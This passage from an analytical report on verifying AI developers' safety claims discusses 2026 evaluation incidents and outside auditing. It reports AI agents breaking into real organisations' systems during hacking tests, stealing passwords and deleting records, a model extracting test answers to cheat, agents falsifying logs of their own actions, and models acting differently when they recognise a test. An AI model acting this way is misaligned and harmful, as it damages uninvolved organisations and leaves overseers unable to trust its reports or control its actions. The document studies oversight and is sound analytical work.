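OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its products would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that surround its coding product. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and marked the test itself, after it knew which failure to look for. METR's remit did not include checking how well the safeguards worked. The result also does not show that OpenAI could contain a model while those safeguards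 were off, which was the claim that failed.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, points to a related gap. OpenAI had earlier stressed the importance of monitoring the models it uses internally, but acknowledged after the attack that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Even a monitor that works well gives no protection where it isn't running, so anyone checking a monitoring claim should first establish which activities the monitor covers.

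### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar events. Anthropic had assumed that its hacking tests ran without internet access, and had told the models so in their instructions. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that this was false for some tests run with an outside partner, because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems.

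The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified its partner and began contacting the organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything, so without the review these incidents might never have been discovered.

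The first account was incomplete. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found runs that its search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did and wrote. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that this search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and incidents are easier to find again once their details are known.

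Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. It took some comfort from the fact that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. The later assessment withdrew much of this:

| Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's later assessment |
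|---|---|
| The models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated | The models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it |
| The newest model stopped when it saw that its target was real | The stop may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns |
| One model obtained a company's passwords and data | The same model also deleted records |

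Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what the models said. It also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Both admissions go against its own interest, so they deserve considerable weight. The July account came six days after the discovery, and its facts about dates and victims have held up much better than its explanation of why the models acted as they did. An analyst should expect the same of any developer's first account of an incident and give the explanation less weight than the chronology.

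### UK AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident while Anthropic was reviewing its own records. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test and contained the problem within about an hour. It found that in ten of the test's 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, did no harm.

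Scientific American reported that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. In the most troubling sequence, an agent tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. A misconfigured test environment was a large part of Anthropic's July explanation for its own incidents, but it cannot explain what these agents did.

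Ten out of 122 is 8 per cent, but this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had set the agents a hacking challenge, connected them to the internet and run them without the usual safeguards, conditions that don't apply when a customer asks a chatbot to edit a letter. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither of the models responsible is on sale in the configuration AISI used.

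The 8 per cent figure also doesn't describe any particular model. AISI tested seven models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unapproved actions, in nine of the ten runs where any occurred. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the remaining five models took none. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, Mythos 5 would have taken unapproved actions in about half of its 17 or so runs. The sample isn't large, and even if all the runs had been alike and independent, the 95 per cent interval around 8 per cent would extend from about 4 to 15 per cent.

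Anthropic's July review shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Six of the 141,006 runs it covered led to a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, although Mythos 5 appears in both sets of records. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. More importantly, Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model might have reached the internet, including any in which it had no reason or opportunity to attack a real system. Neither rate is wrong, but a developer could cite the lower one to reassure people, and a critic could cite the higher one to alarm them.

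### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An outside test can also fail to produce a usable number. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting the expected answers from the test. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

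| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A buyer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work might prefer the first row, while someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might look at the last. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval in the middle row extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

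METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so this external evaluation depends partly on self-reported evidence.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to hide bad news, and the text it approved describes the cheating plainly. The approval requirement matters more when a report doesn't mention a particular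 danger, because METR may have found no such danger or may not have been free to report it.

METR was somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour it saw because the model misbehaved openly, and because OpenAI had detected incidents through extensive monitoring of internal use and told METR about them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that the monitors of their reasoning did not cover. METR's statement was not false, since it had praised the monitoring of internal deployments rather than of tests, but the attack weakened the wider inference that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour.

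### The Future of Life Institute's index

Single incidents can't be used to compare companies, but several groups have tried to compare them using published material. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (planning for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

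The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the domains they knew best from A to F, using an absolute standard and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
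| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers evidence they can reward, and the index counts participation itself as an indicator. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy. Some of the difference between a C and an F therefore reflects openness or opinion.

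The index depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. Its evidence is mostly public: system cards, policies, research papers and interviews, with some journalism and outside benchmarks. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Of the index's six domains, the one on current harms comes closest to assessing observed performance, because it includes four sets of benchmark results and a record of publicly reported incidents.

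The institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to actual safety practice, because leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give reassuring messages that do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. If so, the index's own grades must be unreliable too, since they are based largely on company documents. The finding is also the panel's judgement, not a measured rate of broken promises. Changes in the companies' documents give it firmer support. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous limit. Weakening a pledge is not the same as breaking it, but these changes show that companies may weaken a pledge before they have to act on it.

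The July incidents happened after the index stopped collecting evidence, so they provide a small test of it. Both companies that disclosed break-ins that month ranked at the top, and OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of its tests. The leading companies may run more dangerous tests and look harder for failures, so the incidents don't show that the ranking was reversed. The written comments were a better guide than the grades. They included a recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely within the company, and OpenAI's account of its long-running model soon showed why this was needed.

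### Why evidence about AI models is harder to use

An AI model can change much faster between a test and an emergency than an army or a hospital can. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack and found that the model probed systems outside its tasks more often as training went on. A test that found no such probing in an early version would have been accurate at the time but misleading by the end of the run. Early results can also be too pessimistic. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the released version may behave better. An assessor therefore needs to know which version produced a result and which safeguards were running.

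A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. A battalion at a training centre also knows that it is in an exercise, but an AI model's recognition of a test can distort the result in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks it is being tested, which would make the developer's results too favourable. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. Two of Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model may also behave worse when it treats a situation as a test, because Mythos 5 and an internal research model attacked real systems while writing that they were in a simulation.

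Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to test whether newer models were safer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and that two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Their rate in a real system could be lower, but measuring it there would be unsafe.

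The third difficulty is that developers hold most of the records, and their models can interfere with those records. During the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to falsify the logs of their own actions. METR found clear signs that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In its report of the same day, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different logs or different attempts, but readers cannot tell from the published reports.

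The volume of records adds to the problem, because people can read only a small part of them. METR gave much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as less reliable than human researchers, and much of this work used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic search had flagged. Its tests of new monitors showed one way that AI review can fail, as some of the monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An assessor should ask for records that the model could not have written or altered, such as the victim's own logs.

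### Whether disclosure should count in a developer's favour

Developers can reasonably object to having these incidents held against them. A company that reports an incident has shown that it can detect one and is willing to admit it. If analysts respond by trusting it less, other companies will learn to look less carefully or say nothing. The risk of discouraging disclosure influenced some of METR's choices in drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, though METR stands by the report's conclusions.

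The record supports part of this reply. The delays were mostly in finding the incidents, not in announcing them.

| Incident | From the event to its discovery by the tester | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| AISI's test | At most 3 days | 7 days |

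These figures are good evidence that the developers were candid about incidents once they discovered them, but much weaker evidence that their detection works. OpenAI's candour is harder to judge than Anthropic's. By 20 July, Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so the incident might have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing. Anthropic reported intrusions that the victims had not noticed, and could probably have kept them secret.

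The incidents that companies disclose are also a selected sample. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) credit both companies for disclosing, but argue that the public would not have known if they had stayed silent. (Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification.) Their claim is a little too strong for the Hugging Face case, because the victim had gone public first, but it holds for Anthropic's.

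Whether a disclosure should raise or lower trust depends on how often careful and careless developers have incidents and how often they disclose them. Suppose a careful developer has a serious incident in 20 per cent of years and discloses 80 per cent of them, so it announces one in 16 per cent of years. A careless developer has one in 50 per cent of years and discloses 20 per cent of them, so it announces one in 10 per cent of years. An announcement is then 1.6 times as likely to come from the careful developer. But if the careless developer has an incident in 90 per cent of years, it announces one in 18 per cent, and an announcement is slightly more likely to come from it. In both cases, a year without an announcement is about equally likely for either developer, so a developer should get almost no credit for having reported nothing.

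Since nobody knows the real rates, it is better to judge each incident against the specific claim it tests. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against OpenAI's belief that its tests were isolated. OpenAI's frankness afterwards does not change that, but it is a reason to give more weight to the company's later admissions. A funder or regulator that wants to penalise something without rewarding silence can penalise the failure to act on a known warning, such as the one on 27 June, and not the disclosure.

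## How limited access weakens an outside assessment

Three people, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They initially had only two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. To read all 70,000 or so of the attackers' messages and files between them in six eight-hour days, each investigator would have had to read about eight a minute. They used AI agents instead, but one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

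The visits were still worthwhile, since they gave the public much of what it knows about the attack. But a short visit is better for showing that something happened than that it didn't. A few clear transcripts were enough to prove that agents had tried to falsify their logs. To rule out other kinds of misconduct, the investigators would have needed to search every record, or a sample that OpenAI hadn't chosen. Limited access therefore gives the least support to claims of absence, such as a claim that a model has no dangerous ability or didn't try to evade monitoring.

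### What each kind of access can test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts assessors' access into three categories: the model, information about it, and time. To check claims about what a company does, an assessor also needs to talk to its staff.

Assessors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access covers the whole model, so assessors can trace what happens inside it and train it further. Assessors with no access before release can only test the released product, whose filters may hide what the model can do.

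An assessor who sees only a model's answers can come away more confident than the evidence allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the nonprofit Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 per cent of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison runs.

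An assessor with too little computing power may also report, in good faith, that a model lacks an ability it has. When AISI raised the budget for one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI accepts that a score from such a test is not the limit of what a model can do.

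Documents and data let an assessor check how the developer arrived at a claim. For example, a model that passes a test of whether it resists being shut down may be safe, or the developer may have trained it to pass that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, has argued that outsiders need the training data to tell which is true, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

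Staff know which records exist and what people at the company have argued about. For example, after the warning at OpenAI on 27 June, an assessor would have learned more from the people who responded to it than from the company's leaders.

Developers give outside assessors anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days before release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI each had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. With more time, assessors can design tests for the specific model, fix tests that don't work and repeat the important ones. Rushed testing can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and removed those that came from cheating.

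| Access | What an assessor can test | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Whether it performs a task or refuses in the assessor's own tests | Why it failed, and whether a better test would have succeeded |
| A version without safeguards, with its reasoning | Whether a failure came from inability, refusal or recognition of the test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
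| The model's internal workings | Whether further training or direct probing brings out hidden abilities | How the company trained the model and will use it |
| Documents and data | Whether the company ran the tests it reports, and what it left out | Whether the records are genuine and complete |
| Staff | How people made decisions, and which warnings they discussed | Whether the people the company did not make available would agree |
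| Enough time | Whether a result holds up when the assessor repeats or changes the test | What happens after the assessor leaves |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a small update to an existing model, while a large increase in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They reserve white-box access with comprehensive information mainly for the most important cases, such as when the decision to release a model depends on the outside result. This is a sensible way to ration access, but someone must judge how large the increase is before the assessment starts, and usually only the developer can.

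### Four levels of assurance

An assessor with excellent access to a model may still know little about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade whole audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them.

At AAL-1, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They may have to assume that the model they tested is the one the company uses, and that the company has not left out awkward results. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. They can check a statement against the records, but still have to assume that the records are broadly honest. At AAL-3, they assume less and examine the company's systems and procedures more fully. AAL-4 is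 the only level at which assessors can rule out deception on any matter important enough to change the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments in January 2026 used public information and products already on sale. Developers that allowed more access usually did so under a private contract, and they could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor published. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was better than most, but it fits this description. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, one without the usual restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR could test the model directly, but the questionnaire answers were OpenAI's own reports.

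Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible when the proposal appeared. One obstacle is proving that a set of records is complete and genuine. Agents altered some of the transcripts of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack, so a developer could hand over everything it had in good faith and still mislead an assessor. The tools for studying secret data without copying it are also immature. A secure enclave, for example, is a protected part of a computer in which an assessor can analyse data without taking them away. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that tools of this sort probably have to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations reliably. There are also too few auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a scheme to accredit them. (Several of them work for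 organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.)

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Few readiness reports of any kind carry an expiry date, although one would have been useful for a commander's training grade.

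### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Companies used to bring in outside testers after training, shortly before release. An embedded assessor works inside the developer for a period under agreed terms, and can in principle examine training and internal use as they happen. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in such assessors, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

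Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks developers to do five things:

- choose independent evaluators who keep editorial control and whose pay does not depend on what they find
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
- let them publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions (removals of information before publication) only for a limited time and a short list of purposes, and let them speak freely to the board
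- protect them from retaliation
- give them the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

In a small pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal that it had done so.

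OpenAI began the larger programme on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, the fullest account is OpenAI's own, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

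| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls in training, in tests or in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold some data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
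| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal models, and OpenAI decides whether it gets more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings |

These terms meet the Forum's second condition because OpenAI chose four organisations with different skills. Transluce also meets much of the first, because it keeps editorial control and takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.

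The publication terms are better than in the summer but still fall short. Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the board's safety committee, which will also receive its full findings. But OpenAI may ask it to redact any "non-public information", a much wider category than the Forum's list. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

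None of the assessors has the access of an employee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo will see code, data and training results that bear on its questions. OpenAI may withhold some of this for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

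### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction because a worried employee may not want the company involved.

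Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The published terms support the central complaint, though dismissed employees may have a grievance. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project, and thezvi suggests that the dismissals could make other employees warier of assessors.

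As thezvi points out, none of the programme's four studies is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to examine internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assignment covers a single training run. The failures in June and July were largely failures of people to understand and act on warnings. An assessor could study a model's training in depth without finding out whether OpenAI had fixed that problem.

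OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The reply is partly fair, because the Forum's conditions are a proposal by people outside the developers, and the Forum's letter says such conditions still need codifying. But Altman did not make his promise depend on an industry standard. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. It may have met the accord's commitment to independent assessment of its safety controls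 without keeping Altman's larger promise.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about what the agreed scope meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Neither account settles who is right. If Meinke is right, Apollo might still learn something about whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but claims about internal use or other models would still have to be taken on trust. The public heard about the dispute, which counts in favour of the terms, since they let Apollo describe its limits. The dispute is also an early and fairly mild test of the Forum's condition about retaliation.

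Anthropic made its pledge first, but in mid-November TecnoAndroid said OpenAI appeared to be the first to put the idea into practice. Until Anthropic publishes comparable terms, an analyst should treat its programme as a promise. OpenAI's case shows that the details of an agreement can make it much weaker than the headline suggests.

### What to conclude from withheld evidence

Suppose a test result is blacked out in an assessor's report. An analyst initially puts the chance that the result is unfavourable to the developer at 30 per cent. The analyst also thinks the developer withholds 40 per cent of favourable results, because these too can contain trade secrets, and 80 per cent of unfavourable ones.

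Out of 100 such results, 30 would be unfavourable, and the developer would withhold 24 of them. It would also withhold 28 of the 70 favourable ones. So 24 of the 52 withheld results are unfavourable, and a redaction raises the chance that a result is unfavourable from 30 to 46 per cent. This is because the developer is twice as likely to withhold an unfavourable result as a favourable one (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). If it withheld both kinds at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 30 per cent, whatever share of its results it withheld.

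Some people draw a much stronger conclusion and treat any failure to publish as evidence of poor safety. Economists call the argument for this unravelling. Imagine developers whose true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody published, readers would assume that each developer had the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish, so readers can assume the worst of any developer that stays silent.

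The argument fails when some developers have a good reason for silence. Suppose that security or a contract prevents a quarter of them from publishing, whatever their scores. The process then stops when readers assume that a silent developer scored about 33. Half of the silent developers cannot publish, and their scores average 50. The other half chose silence because they scored below 33, and their scores average about 17. Neither readers nor developers have any reason to change what they do, so readers still can't tell which developers have a good reason for silence.

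The same applies to a single developer's redactions. In the next table, the developer has legitimate reasons to withhold a share of all its results, but it also hides two thirds of the unfavourable results it could safely have published. The starting chance of an unfavourable result is again 30 per cent.

| Results withheld for legitimate reasons | Favourable results withheld | Unfavourable results withheld | Chance that a withheld result is unfavourable |
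|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The developer is equally willing to hide bad news in each row, but the more it redacts for legitimate reasons, the weaker the evidence any redaction gives that it is hiding bad news. A broad confidentiality rule therefore helps a dishonest developer, even if the rule has a respectable purpose.

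Transluce's agreement with OpenAI comes close to the last row, because it bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal models, good or bad. Readers will therefore learn almost nothing about a particular internal model from Transluce's silence about it. OpenAI knew much more than Transluce about these models when they agreed on the rule, so the rule might reflect what OpenAI expected an assessor to find, but this justifies slight suspicion at most. Redactions can be more informative when a company chooses them after reading a draft, as Anthropic did with METR's report on AI speeding up its research.

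Even an honest developer may withhold bad news more often than good. A report that an attack succeeded may contain the method, while a report that a safeguard stopped every attack may contain little that would help an attacker. A redaction can therefore be evidence that the withheld results are bad, but an analyst should not infer bad faith from that alone.

Asking someone who has read the missing passage is better still. Apollo and Transluce may say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and a statement that a redaction changed nothing should usually outweigh any calculation of this sort. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not reveal OpenAI's redactions, so readers could not even begin such a calculation. In that situation, the absence of a reported problem deserves little weight.

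### Security, trade secrets and wider access

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An assessor who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and a leak would give that knowledge to attackers. Even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and structure, which a skilled analyst can work out from the probabilities it returns. Assessors often work for several developers and could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Reuters reported in October that companies feared losing secrets to rivals in this way, according to CNA.

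Outside testers can also cause accidents, so a developer that demands evidence of careful working methods before handing over a powerful model is not necessarily hiding anything. OpenAI described a hacking test, run by an outside firm called Irregular, in which the test environment should have had no internet connection but did. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and OpenAI's model broke into the real one.

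Developers can address most of these dangers by controlling how assessors work, without keeping them out. Charnock and colleagues list methods from other industries, such as reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, records of every file an assessor opens, and access limited to what the task requires. A developer can let assessors study a model's internal workings through a controlled connection without giving them a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of a team, or having an AI system summarise what the assessors may not read. Such a summary would need checking, given what the Hugging Face investigators found when they relied on AI agents. The public version of a report can also leave out secrets that remain in the full version for the board and, in some cases, regulators.

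Assessors also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer sees the questions in advance, they may end up in the training data, and a later model may pass without being any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a sound arrangement has to protect both sides' privacy, and considers cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to do this. Until such methods work for large models, assessors can withhold some tests from the developer and run them on site with their own tools, as Transluce has arranged to do.

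Short visits are harder to justify on security grounds, since an assessor who already has clearance, a company laptop and an escort poses little additional danger in the fourth week. The main drawback of a longer visit is that the developer has to assign staff to it and may have to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each assessment and adopting standard terms so that the two sides spend less of the available time negotiating. The developer can also reduce the delay by letting assessors in during training, while there is still time to act on what they find.

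## Incentives of those who report and those who assess

A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that all the training higher headquarters required of company commanders added up to 297 days, and commanders had 256 days in which to do it. A commander who used every available day could have finished about 86 per cent of the training, but units could rarely report that they had left anything out.

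Wong and Gerras cite this study in *Lying to Ourselves, Part One* to explain how officers who consider themselves honest come to send false reports. They talked to scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders and Pentagon staff. The discussions tended to begin with firm denials, but after about 20 minutes the officers would mention "fudging" or "checking the box" and then give examples.

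One captain said that a squad of nine would have its smartest member take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were fit to use, although he knew they would all break down if anyone ordered him to move them. Companies in one brigade had to submit their weekly reports on Wednesday so that the brigade could submit its own on Friday, and they ended up describing events that had not yet happened.

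In these cases, officers could misreport without any plan to deceive, because they had more to do than time allowed, their superiors would not accept "not done" as an answer, and some thought the figures made no difference. The people who received the reports often knew this. Pentagon staff told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and one admitted having sent in inaccurate data in an earlier post.

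Wong and Gerras did not choose their officers at random or count false reports, so they cannot show how common such reports are. Their study is better evidence of how the reports arise, because the officers were admitting something against their own interest. An Inspector General's report from 2012 also supports them, because companies had not managed to complete all the mandatory tasks in their deployment cycle at any of the 16 locations it covered.

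An analyst can use the same arithmetic. If the work behind a report would have taken more time than was available, some of the report must be false, however honest its writers are. For an AI developer, the analyst could add up the time needed for the tests that its safety framework promises and compare the total with the time between the final version of a model and its release. Wong and Gerras recommend imposing fewer requirements and sometimes accepting a truthful report of 85 per cent compliance. A regulator that keeps adding questions and accepts only "yes" will get that answer whether or not it is true.

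### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Assessors also have reasons to be lenient. Officers told GAO that Army evaluators softened their reports to protect commanders' careers, even though the evaluators did not depend on the unit for their pay. Private auditors have a further reason, because the company they judge usually pays their fee. The best evidence of how this affects their reports, and of what might improve them, comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

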